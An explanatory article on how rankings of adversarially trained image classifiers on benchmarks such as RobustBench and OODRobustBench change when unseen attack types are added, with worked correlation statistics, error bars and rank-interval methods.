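# How rankings of adversarial defenses change when new attack types are added to the evaluation

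## What does it mean for a new attack to reorder defenses?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually, an attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts a person hardly notices. The classifier then gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. A defense is a model, or a method for training one, intended to label such inputs correctly. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and complained that it is often unclear which proposed defenses improve robustness at all.

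Researchers mostly judge defenses by ranking them on their accuracy under one type of attack. Testing the same defenses against a different type of attack gives each one a second score, and ranking them by that score may produce a different order.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker can make to an input and how large those changes may be. The size limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Benchmark designers try to keep it small enough that the true label survives, so a dog should still look like a dog after the largest allowed change. Most evaluations also assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which is called the white-box setting.

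To limit the size of a change, researchers have to measure it, and most work uses a norm, a formula that turns the list of pixel changes into one number. For example, an attacker might change the four pixel values of a toy image by 3, −4, 0 and 0 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, here √(3² + 4²) = 5.
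- The L1 norm is the sum of all the changes with their signs dropped, here 3 + 4 = 7.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) shows a picture of a black swan altered under an L-infinity limit, which here keeps every red, green and blue value within 32 of the original. The limit doesn't restrict how many pixels can change, and all of them may well have changed.

Papers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so they write budgets as fractions of 255. Croce and colleagues allow 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes.

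These limits allow quite different sets of images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each). Changing every number by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget, but the total change has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Using the whole L2 budget on a single number changes it by half its range, about sixteen times what the L-infinity budget permits. Neither set contains the other, so a model that withstands every image in one set may still fail on images in the other.

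### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The defense behind most of the rankings is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that an attack has already altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimization problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

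Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, L is the loss (a number that is high when the model is wrong), E is the average over the data, and S is the threat model. The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, changes every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back inside the budget if it has left. They found that runs from many different starting points ended at similar loss values, and proposed PGD as a "universal" adversary among methods that rely on gradients. "Universal" here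 refers only to ways of searching inside S. They used an L-infinity limit for S throughout and named broader notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future work. Training this way uses no images outside S. Later sections use "seen attack" for the attack type that a defense's makers used to train or select it, and "unseen attack" for any other type.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors, and so a weak attack makes a defense look more robust than it is.

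### How RobustBench produces a ranking

Overstated robustness of this sort was common enough that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new defense. It combines four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximize. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, accuracy was below the published figure in nearly every case, and by over ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommended it as a minimum test for any new defense and did not present it as definitive.

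RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on that test. It runs the four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and ranks models by their remaining accuracy, or by a lower figure if anyone has found a more damaging attack. Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, use random components, or run an optimization loop at prediction time. They argue that these features mostly make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Each table uses the threat model that its entries trained for, so the leaderboard tests every defense on its seen attack.

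As of April 2026, RobustBench's main table, for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, listed 98 defenses and one undefended model. The top defense classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly, while the undefended model scored 94.78% and 0%. The equivalent table for CIFAR-100 listed 38 defenses, with a best score of 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 defended models across these two tables and two others, which held 20 for CIFAR-10 under L2 and 30 for ImageNet. It put average robust accuracy in the main table at 53.44%. The newest entries in the main table date from 2024, but researchers still pick models from RobustBench. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which compared robust classifiers with human vision, started from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models and kept the 17 that were independent of the models used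 to generate its images.

Some of the reordering in the main table comes from stronger attacks under the same threat model. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, and Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack score, calls it the most robust model. An additional attack tailored to it lowered the figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench lists it second. A model built on neural differential equations would rank fifth with its AutoAttack score of 71.28%, but adversarial examples transferred from a related model lowered that to 64.20%, and it ranks sixteenth. In both cases, the AutoAttack score was too high. When a new attack type is added, a defense's old and new scores can both be correct.

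### Attacks outside the usual norms

AutoAttack's four components search for adversarial examples in different ways, but they all stay within the same norm limit, which an attacker outside a benchmark doesn't have to follow.

Spatial attacks move pixels instead of changing their values. StAdv warps the image by giving each pixel its own small displacement. Elastic adapts StAdv to larger images by smoothing the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together. ReColor (short for ReColorAdv) changes the image's colours without moving pixels.

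Perceptual attacks limit how different the altered image looks from the original. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured this difference with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. In their study with human viewers, LPIPS tracked how often people noticed the change, with a correlation of 0.94 for the best version. They built two attacks on it. PPGD works like PGD, but pulls the image back whenever its LPIPS distance exceeds the budget. LPA lets the search exceed the budget but adds a penalty for doing so, which it adjusts until it finds an example within the budget.

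The remaining families come mostly from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Its JPEG attack converts small patches of the image into frequencies, as the file format does, changes the frequency values and converts them back. Three more attacks add a visual effect to the image and optimize it to make the model misclassify the result. Snow adjusts the intensity and direction of simulated snowflakes, Fog adjusts the parameters of a fog-rendering algorithm, and Gabor adjusts the orientation and other properties of a patterned noise. These four, with Elastic and an L1 attack, make up the 2019 test suite. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title in 2023, with a core suite of eight attacks. The new suite keeps JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, drops Fog and L1, and adds Wood (overlaid rings), Glitch (shifted colour bands),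 Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (coarse blocks).

In most of these attacks, the budget limits the settings of the effect, such as the brightness of a snowflake or the length of a displacement, rather than directly limiting the pixel change. Budgets are therefore not comparable between attacks. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues trained models with a budget of 32 for L-infinity and 1,600 for Gabor, and nobody can tell from those figures which is harsher. Evaluators have to choose how to calibrate the budgets, and their choice affects the result.

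### Lower scores, level scores and changed order

Suppose someone has two defenses, A and B, both trained against L-infinity attacks, and tests them a second time with a warping attack. The figures below are invented.

| | Robust accuracy, L-infinity attack (seen) | Robust accuracy, warping attack (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 60% | 15% |
| Defense B | 50% | 35% |

A leads by 10 points in the first column and trails by 20 in the second. This is a rank reversal. On a plain average B now comes out ahead, 42.5% to 37.5%, because its lead under the new attack is larger than its deficit under the old one. Had B led the second column by only 5 points, the order would still have flipped there but not in the average, so a reversal under one attack does not always change the overall ranking. (How to put a number on such changes across dozens of defenses is a matter for rank statistics.)

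Both defenses also lost accuracy, which people easily mistake for reordering. If the second column had read 40% and 30%, the new attack would have been harder on both defenses, but A would still be the better model. This pattern is uniform loss. If the column had read 3% and 2%, the result would have been collapse, with both defenses broken and almost nothing left to rank. "Robustness does not carry over to unseen attacks" fairly describes all three tables, but only the original one shows a reordering.

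All three patterns occur in real measurements, sometimes within a single experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Under an L-infinity attack, the model with ordinary L-infinity training scored 49.0%, and the model trained with TRADES, a variant with a different loss function, scored 52.5%. An L2 attack lowered their scores to 19.2% and 23.3% but left their order unchanged. A third model, trained against L2 attacks, scored only 39.5% under the L-infinity attack but 47.8% under the L2 attack, so it moved from last to first among the three. Under LPA, the three scored 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%.

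The reversal in that experiment is the least surprising kind, because the third model was trained against L2 attacks. None of the three models was trained against StAdv, but the L2-trained model also overtook the ordinary L-infinity one on that attack, by 7.8% to 4.8%. Both scores are so close to zero that this reversal may be of little use even if it is real.

The order of defenses can also change without an attacker. The documentation for the RobustBench software, by Croce and colleagues, includes a small test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy simulated fog, which was not optimized to fool the models. Three L-infinity defenses with leaderboard scores of 59.53%, 53.42% and 49.25% classified 31.1%, 22.0% and 38.8% of the images correctly, so the one with the lowest leaderboard score did best of the three. The undefended model did better than all of them, at 74.4%. Fog is an unfavourable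 case, and adversarial training helps on average over the full set of corruptions, according to the documentation.

Some researchers object to judging a defense on attacks it never claimed to stop. Croce and colleagues, following the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, list testing under threat models other than the training one among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. This seems right as a rule for checking a paper's claims, since a model's failure in snow doesn't contradict a claim that it is robust to L-infinity changes. Kang and colleagues instead take the position of whoever deploys the model, who can't choose the attack. Their example is online advertisers, who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Croce and colleagues also describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

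For that person, the three patterns call for different decisions. After a uniform loss, the top-ranked defense is still the best choice, but it will be less robust than expected. After a collapse, none of the candidates is good enough against the new attack, so the person may as well choose by clean accuracy or running cost. After a reordering, the model chosen from the leaderboard is the wrong one. That mistake can be serious because robust models already tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. In Bunzel's comparison, the CIFAR-10 defenses under L-infinity trail undefended models of the same or a similar architecture by 7.59 points on average. Someone who picks A in the invented table gives up some accuracy of this kind and gets 15% under the warping attack, when B would have given 35%.

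## How is a change in ranking measured?

A reversal between two defenses is easy to see in a table, but the 98 defenses in RobustBench's main table make 4,753 pairs, and a second attack could reverse any number of them. Researchers usually summarize the comparison with a correlation, a number that is high when the defenses that do well on one score also do well on the other. Four kinds of correlation are common, and they can give quite different impressions of the same data.

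### Six models that differ only in training budget

For example, in the 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class of ImageNet. They trained each model against one attack type, up to one maximum budget. Six were trained against L-infinity attacks, with maximum budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0–255 scale.

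The attacks were targeted, so each had to make the model output a particular wrong class, chosen at random for each image. This is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies aren't comparable with AutoAttack scores. During training, the L-infinity attack ran for 10 steps, with a random budget between zero and the maximum. During testing, every attack ran for 200 steps, at six fixed budgets per attack type.

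Because budgets aren't comparable between attack types, Kang and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by what direct training achieves. ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that adversarially trained models reached against attack A at budget ε. The unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) of a model M against A is then

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

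For L-infinity, ATA falls from 84.6% at the smallest budget to 12.9% at the largest and averages 60.5%. A UAR of 89.1 therefore corresponds to an average accuracy of 53.9%.

The summary score, mUAR, is the unweighted mean of UAR over the six attack types in the 2019 suite, all unseen by these models. Kang and colleagues chose the budgets so that ATA values would roughly match across attack types, but the match is loose. At the largest budget, ATA is 64.7% for Fog and 1.1% for JPEG. One extra point of average accuracy adds about 1.7 to a model's JPEG score and 1.3 to its Fog score.

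| Training budget (L-infinity) | UAR, L-infinity (seen) | Place | mUAR (unseen) | Place | Difference in place, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 6 | 30.7 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 5 | 36.9 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 4 | 42.3 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 3 | 42.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 1 | 37.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 2 | 31.8 | 5 | 9 |

Both scores rise up to a budget of 4. After that, the seen score keeps rising until 16, while mUAR levels off and then drops by about ten points. Kang and colleagues concluded that training with large budgets fits the model to L-infinity changes and makes it less robust to other attacks.

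### Four correlations for the same six models

Spearman's rho compares places. For each of the n models, take the difference d between its two places, square it, and add up the squares:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The last column of the table adds up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/210 ≈ 0.31.

Kendall's tau compares pairs. If the same model leads on both scores, the pair is concordant. If the lead changes hands, the pair is discordant, which is the same thing as a rank reversal. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

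τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Six models make 15 pairs. The budget-1 model trails the other five on both scores, which gives five concordant pairs. The budget-2 model trails budgets 4, 8 and 16 on both scores, which gives three more, but it overtakes budget 32 on mUAR, which is the first reversal. Budget 4 overtakes 8, 16 and 32, and budget 8 overtakes 16 and 32, for five more reversals. Budgets 16 and 32 keep their order and form the ninth concordant pair. With nine concordant pairs and six reversals, τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

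Pearson's r uses the scores themselves rather than the places. With x for one score, y for the other and a bar for the mean,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here the numerator is 143.6 and the denominator is 422.4, so r ≈ 0.34. R-squared is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit on the other score accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals r², which is about 0.12 here.

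Pearson's r, R-squared, rho and tau all fail to detect a uniform loss. If a new attack took exactly 20 points off every defense, each of them would equal 1. Pearson's r measures only how well a straight line fits, and one extreme model can change it a lot. R-squared has both problems and also loses the sign, so it can't be used to tell a ranking that holds from one that reverses. Rho and tau depend only on order, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10.

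When many defenses have similar scores, a small change in score can cause a large change in rank. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models on changed images and changed attacks. In its combined ranking of CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, the models in places 27 and 59 score 34.80% and 32.40%, so a defense can fall about 30 places by losing 2.4 points.

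The rank correlation between two attacks does not determine how a combined leaderboard changes when one replaces the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked image classifiers by a score that combined several qualities, then replaced its usual adversarial test with AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.64. But nearly all the models did very poorly under AutoAttack, with a mean accuracy of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The few adversarially trained models scored 0.6 to 0.7, about twenty standard deviations above the mean, and took all of the top five places in the combined ranking.

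### From R-squared to reversed pairs

Benchmark papers often report R-squared, but tau is the easiest of the four statistics to interpret because it converts directly into the share of pairs whose order reversed. Without ties, the shares of concordant and discordant pairs add up to 1 and differ by τ, so the discordant, or reversed, share is (1 − τ)/2. In the six-model example, this share is 0.4, or six of the 15 pairs.

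A known formula connects r to tau when the two scores are jointly normal, which roughly means that both follow bell curves and a straight line relates them. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives it as Greiner's relation:

τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

Substituting this into (1 − τ)/2 gives a reversed share of arccos(r)/π. For an R-squared of 0.9, r is 0.949 and τ is 0.795, so about 10% of pairs swap. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the corresponding large-sample formula for Spearman's rho, (6/π) arcsin(r/2). The last column below applies the reversed share to a table the size of RobustBench's.

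| R-squared | r | Rho | Tau | Pairs reversed | Reversed pairs among 98 defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 3% | about 150 |
| 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 10% | about 490 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 18% | about 880 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 25% | about 1,190 |

These shares are approximate because real leaderboard scores aren't exactly normal. Li and colleagues report both R-squared and rank correlation for their CIFAR-10 models, so the assumption of normal scores can be checked. Between the seen L-infinity score and the average over four attacks outside the usual norms, R-squared was 0.62 and the rank correlation was 0.85. Normal scores with that R-squared would have a rank correlation of only 0.77. The estimated share of reversed pairs is 21% when calculated from R-squared and 17% when calculated from the rank correlation. The second estimate is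 probably more accurate, because rank correlation is calculated directly from the models' order.

Some defenses swap places even when no new attack type is added. *GREAT Score* (2023) ranked defenses by AutoAttack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.3 and again at 0.7, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.9485. By the same conversion, roughly one pair in ten changed order when only the budget changed. A study that adds a new attack type and finds 10% of pairs reversed has therefore found no more reordering than this change in budget produced.

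### Why a good correlation can hide a bad top

Nobody deploys the 60th defense on a leaderboard, so the order near the top matters most. In the six-model example, a buyer would hardly consider the models with budgets 1 and 2, which have the lowest L-infinity scores. Without them, the remaining four take places 4, 3, 1 and 2 on the seen attack and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the unseen ones. The squared differences are 9, 1, 4 and 4, so

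ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(4 × 15) = −0.8

Dropping two weak models turns a mildly positive correlation into a strongly negative one. Tau falls from 0.2 to −0.67 because five of the six remaining pairs are reversals, and r falls from 0.34 to −0.72. R-squared rises from 0.12 to 0.51 because squaring removes the minus sign, so someone who saw only R-squared would think the L-infinity score had become a better guide.

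The two weak models raised the correlation because they scored below nearly every other model on both measures. Eight of the nine concordant pairs included at least one of them. A long leaderboard has many weak entries, such as early defenses and small networks, and any pair with one weak and one strong model is likely to be concordant.

Rankings can change more among the top models than in the whole field, even when the relationship between the two scores is the same everywhere. If the scores are jointly normal with an R-squared of 0.9, about a tenth of all pairs of models reverse order from one score to the other. Among the top tenth of models on the first score, R-squared is about 0.6 and close to a quarter of pairs reverse, because these models are close together on that score but scatter as widely around the regression line as the whole field does.

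Performance measures can agree less among stronger models. When Li and colleagues dropped weaker models from their regressions, correlations that were already low became lower still, such as those for fog, noise and contrast, which are changes to the images rather than to the attack type. They concluded that the models that break the trend are mostly strong ones. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), which covers 6,466 small network designs, found that rankings by clean and by robust accuracy agreed well among lower-ranked designs but differed near the top.

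Language-model benchmarks provide a more extreme case. *BenchScope* (2026) compared models' scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test. Across a wide range of model sizes, the correlation was about +0.5, because larger models generally do better on both. Among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, it was −0.68. The overall figure would therefore mislead anyone choosing a model in that size range.

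Plain tau is poorly suited to this problem because it treats a swap at the top of the ranking the same as one at the bottom. With 98 defenses, tau falls by 0.0004 whether the first two or the last two swap places. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) covers several remedies, such as computing tau on only the top k entries or giving more weight to pairs near the top. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks components inside language models, uses a weighted tau for this reason. The choice of weights is somewhat arbitrary, though. For a person picking one defense, a more direct measure is how much robustness to unseen attacks they lose by choosing based on scores against seen attacks.

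### What choosing on the L-infinity score costs

Kang and colleagues also trained models against L2 attacks. The four with the largest budgets scored as follows.

| Training budget (L2) | Clean accuracy | UAR, L-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Suppose someone chooses from ten models, six of them L-infinity models, by picking the one with the best L-infinity score. They would pick the L-infinity model with budget 16, which has a UAR of 89.1 and an mUAR of 37.5. The L2 model with budget 2,400 ranks fifth on the L-infinity score but has the highest mUAR, 50.7. The chosen model's mUAR is 13.2 points lower than that, or about a quarter lower.

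The chosen model does score 9.5 points higher in UAR against L-infinity attacks, equivalent to 5.7 points of average accuracy. That would be a reasonable tradeoff for someone sure to face only L-infinity attackers. For anyone else it looks poor, especially since the model is also less accurate on clean images (74.5% against 76.8%).

If the buyer had considered only L-infinity models, the best of which had an mUAR of 42.3, the loss would have been 4.8 points. The other 8.4 points come from overlooking L2 training. Over all ten models, rho and tau are both 0.2, and neither indicates how large this loss is.

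### How much of a ranking is chance

Every accuracy so far comes from a finite set of test images, and another set of equally good images would have produced slightly different numbers. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays for this reason. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers that are either right or wrong, where p is the accuracy and n the number of test items:

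SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller wrote about language-model evaluations, but the formula also applies to images. A robust accuracy of 65% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.48 percentage points. On 1,000 images, which evaluators may use when attacks are slow, the standard error is 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so in the smaller test the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 68%.

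The difference between two defenses' scores includes the sampling error of both. If the scores come from separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 0.67 points when both defenses score about 65% on 10,000 images. The gap must then reach about 1.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, or 4.2 points with 1,000 images. In the 1,000-image fog test in the RobustBench documentation, the defense with the lowest leaderboard score beat the next best by 7.7 points, well above the 4.2-point threshold.

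A comparison between two defenses is more informative when both are tested on the same images. Wang (2025) explains why in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using exams as an analogy. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better.

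For defenses, the paired comparison uses only the images on which the two disagree. Let b be the share that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose defense A is right and defense B is wrong on 550 of 10,000 images, and the reverse is true on 450. A leads by one percentage point, with a paired standard error of 0.32 points, so the lead is more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. If both defenses are about 65% accurate, the same lead would be only 1.5 standard errors in an unpaired test, which is inconclusive.

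The gain from comparing models image by image depends on how often they fail on the same images, and ordinary classifiers often do. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that, in the same collection of models, fewer than 9% of images, and usually fewer than 5%, were ones that the less accurate model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. These models were not under attack. If robust models under attack agree as often, a gap of about 0.8 points on 10,000 images is enough to tell two models apart.

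Many neighbouring defenses on a leaderboard are separated by even less than that. In Li and colleagues' 2023 list for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the top ten scores ran from 70.76% to 64.74%, and the gaps between them were 1.26, 1.73, 0.43, 0.55, 0.55, 0.21, 0.16, 1.05 and 0.08 points. Only one gap exceeds the unpaired threshold of 1.3, and only three exceed 0.8. If a new attack swaps the defenses in places 6 and 7, which were 0.21 points apart, their original order may not have reflected a real difference.

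The six-model example is also subject to sampling error. ImageNet-100 has 5,000 validation images, so the standard error is at most about 1.1 points for an mUAR and at most about 1.5 points for a difference between two models. The models with budgets 4 and 8 are 0.1 points apart, so they are effectively tied. If their order were reversed, rho would be 0.37 instead of 0.31 over all six models, and −0.6 instead of −0.8 over the last four. The other five reversals involve gaps of at least three standard errors on both scores, and the 13.2-point loss is more than eight standard errors.

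Those error bars leave out the randomness of training, since a second run with the same settings gives a slightly different model. Kang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with new random seeds and found only minor deviations. The small number of models is a bigger limitation. If the six models were a random draw from a wider population, the variance formula in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* would give a tau near 0.2 a standard error of about 0.34. The 0.2 therefore describes how these models respond to a larger budget, but it is too imprecise to use as an estimate for defenses in general.

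### Error bars for places

A leaderboard could print a range of places for each defense instead of a single place. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build such ranges by comparing every pair of models with a paired test, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. They then count how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. For example, if three of 98 defenses are significantly better than a given one and 90 are significantly worse, its true place lies between 4 and 8. They also suggest ignoring differences below a chosen margin, such as two points, because a large enough test set makes even a trivial lead significant.

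The bootstrap, a popular shortcut that resamples the test items, can give inaccurate ranges for a model's rank. In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), bootstrap ranges contained the true rank only 66% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98% for ranges from paired tests.

Testing on more images narrows these ranges, but only for the attacks already in the test. Neuhof and Benjamini found the same kind of problem when ranking 15 language models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Each model had its own rank when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, the ranges overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. In evaluations of adversarial defenses, the attack types correspond to the subjects, and there are rarely more than a handful.

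*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* also gives a way to predict a model's rank on an untested task, provided the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose an evaluator knows a defense's exact rank under six attack types. If a seventh comes from the same distribution, each of the seven ranks is equally likely to be the best or the worst. The chance that the new rank falls outside the range of the first six can therefore be as high as 2/7, or 29%, however many images the evaluator used. This limit is not guaranteed if an attacker deliberately looks for an attack unlike the first six, because that attack does not come from the same distribution.

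## How well does accuracy on the seen attack predict accuracy on unseen ones?

A defense's accuracy on its seen attack is a good predictor of its accuracy under a larger budget or another norm, but a poor one when the attacker warps the image or uses a perceptual distance. Most of the evidence comes from OODRobustBench (ICML 2024), a benchmark for which Li and colleagues tested 706 robust models.

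### How OODRobustBench tests a model

Some of the 706 models come from RobustBench and other published work, and Li and colleagues trained the rest themselves. The models form three groups, according to their training images and seen attack:

- CIFAR-10, L-infinity changes of up to 8/255
- CIFAR-10, L2 changes of up to 0.5
- ImageNet, L-infinity changes of up to 4/255

The OODRobustBench website contrasts this with an earlier analysis in RobustBench, which found linear trends under three kinds of changed images but covered only 39 models with similar architectures.

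The study required 60,700 adversarial evaluations, too many to run with AutoAttack, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. Accuracies under the two attacks differed by an average of 0.16 points on RobustBench's public models, so the substitution probably matters little here.

Each model is then tested against six unseen attacks on the ordinary test images. Two are norm attacks, whose budgets depend on the model group. CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity training get an L-infinity budget of 12/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5, while the other two groups get 8/255 and 1. The other four attacks are the same for all models: PPGD and LPA with a perceptual budget of 0.5, StAdv with 0.05 and ReColor with 0.06. The model's threat-shift score is the unweighted mean of the six accuracies.

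A separate set of tests keeps the seen attack and changes the images. For each dataset, it uses four alternative collections of photographs or artwork and 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. These tests don't measure accuracy on new attack types, but they count for half of the benchmark's overall ranking.

### The fit, attack by attack

For each unseen attack, Li and colleagues plotted every model as a point, with its seen accuracy on one axis and its unseen accuracy on the other, and fitted a straight line. These are the R-squared values:

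| Unseen attack | CIFAR-10, L-infinity models | CIFAR-10, L2 models | ImageNet, L-infinity models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, new budget | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| L2, new budget | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Mean of all six | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Accuracy on the seen attack has a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy on every norm attack in every group. Li and colleagues conclude that seen accuracy is useful for choosing a model that has to withstand other budgets and norms, but that it correlates weakly with robustness to attacks outside the norms. The results for PPGD, StAdv and LPA fit the second conclusion. ReColor is an exception, at least for models with L-infinity training.

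The reassuring result in the bottom row mostly reflects the three attacks that are easy to predict. Because all six regressions use the same scores on the seen attack, the line for the mean is the average of the six lines. For the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, the two norm attacks and ReColor account for 87% of its slope. One of those three is the seen attack with a 50% larger budget.

The same thing happens in the average over the four attacks outside the usual norms, which had an R-squared of 0.62. ReColor alone accounts for about three-quarters of that slope. As a typical value for such attacks, 0.62 is too high for three of them and too low for the fourth.

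Li and colleagues also report a rank correlation and a slope for each attack. The table below gives these for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models. It also gives the estimated share of reversed pairs, using the same conversion as before and treating the published rank correlation as Spearman's rho. The last two columns show the accuracy the fitted line predicts on each attack for a defense with 60% accuracy on the seen attack and for an imaginary one with 100%.

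| Unseen attack | Rank correlation | Pairs reversed | Slope | Prediction at 60% seen | Prediction at 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 12/255 | 0.99 | 4% | 0.96 | 40% | 79% |
| ReColor | 0.93 | 11% | 1.1 | 73% | over 100% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.82 | 19% | 0.36 | 65% | 79% |
| PPGD | 0.65 | 27% | 0.21 | 9% | 18% |
| LPA | 0.55 | 31% | 0.026 | 1% | 2% |
| StAdv | 0.44 | 35% | 0.13 | 7% | 12% |

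If accuracy on the seen attack were unrelated to accuracy on the unseen one, half of the pairs of defenses would reverse order. Even under StAdv, the worst case, somewhat fewer than half do. But someone who chooses between two defenses by their L-infinity scores would still pick the one that does worse against StAdv's warping about a third of the time.

LPA has the lowest R-squared, 0.02, but a rank correlation of 0.55. If scores were normally distributed, that R-squared would correspond to a rank correlation of about 0.13. The likely explanation is that a few models score far above the rest, which affects a linear fit much more than a rank correlation. The order matters little, since the fitted line rises by only a quarter of a point for every ten points of seen accuracy. LPA breaks nearly all of these defenses, so it lowers their accuracy more than it changes their order.

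On ImageNet, LPA reduces accuracy to almost zero. The fitted line is flat at about 0.1%, so the R-squared is 0.01 because there are almost no differences between models to predict. StAdv also drives ImageNet models close to zero, with a predicted accuracy of only 2% for a model that scores 50% on the seen attack. Its rank correlation is still 0.80, so models with higher L-infinity accuracy usually do better against warping too, but the differences are too small to be of much practical use.

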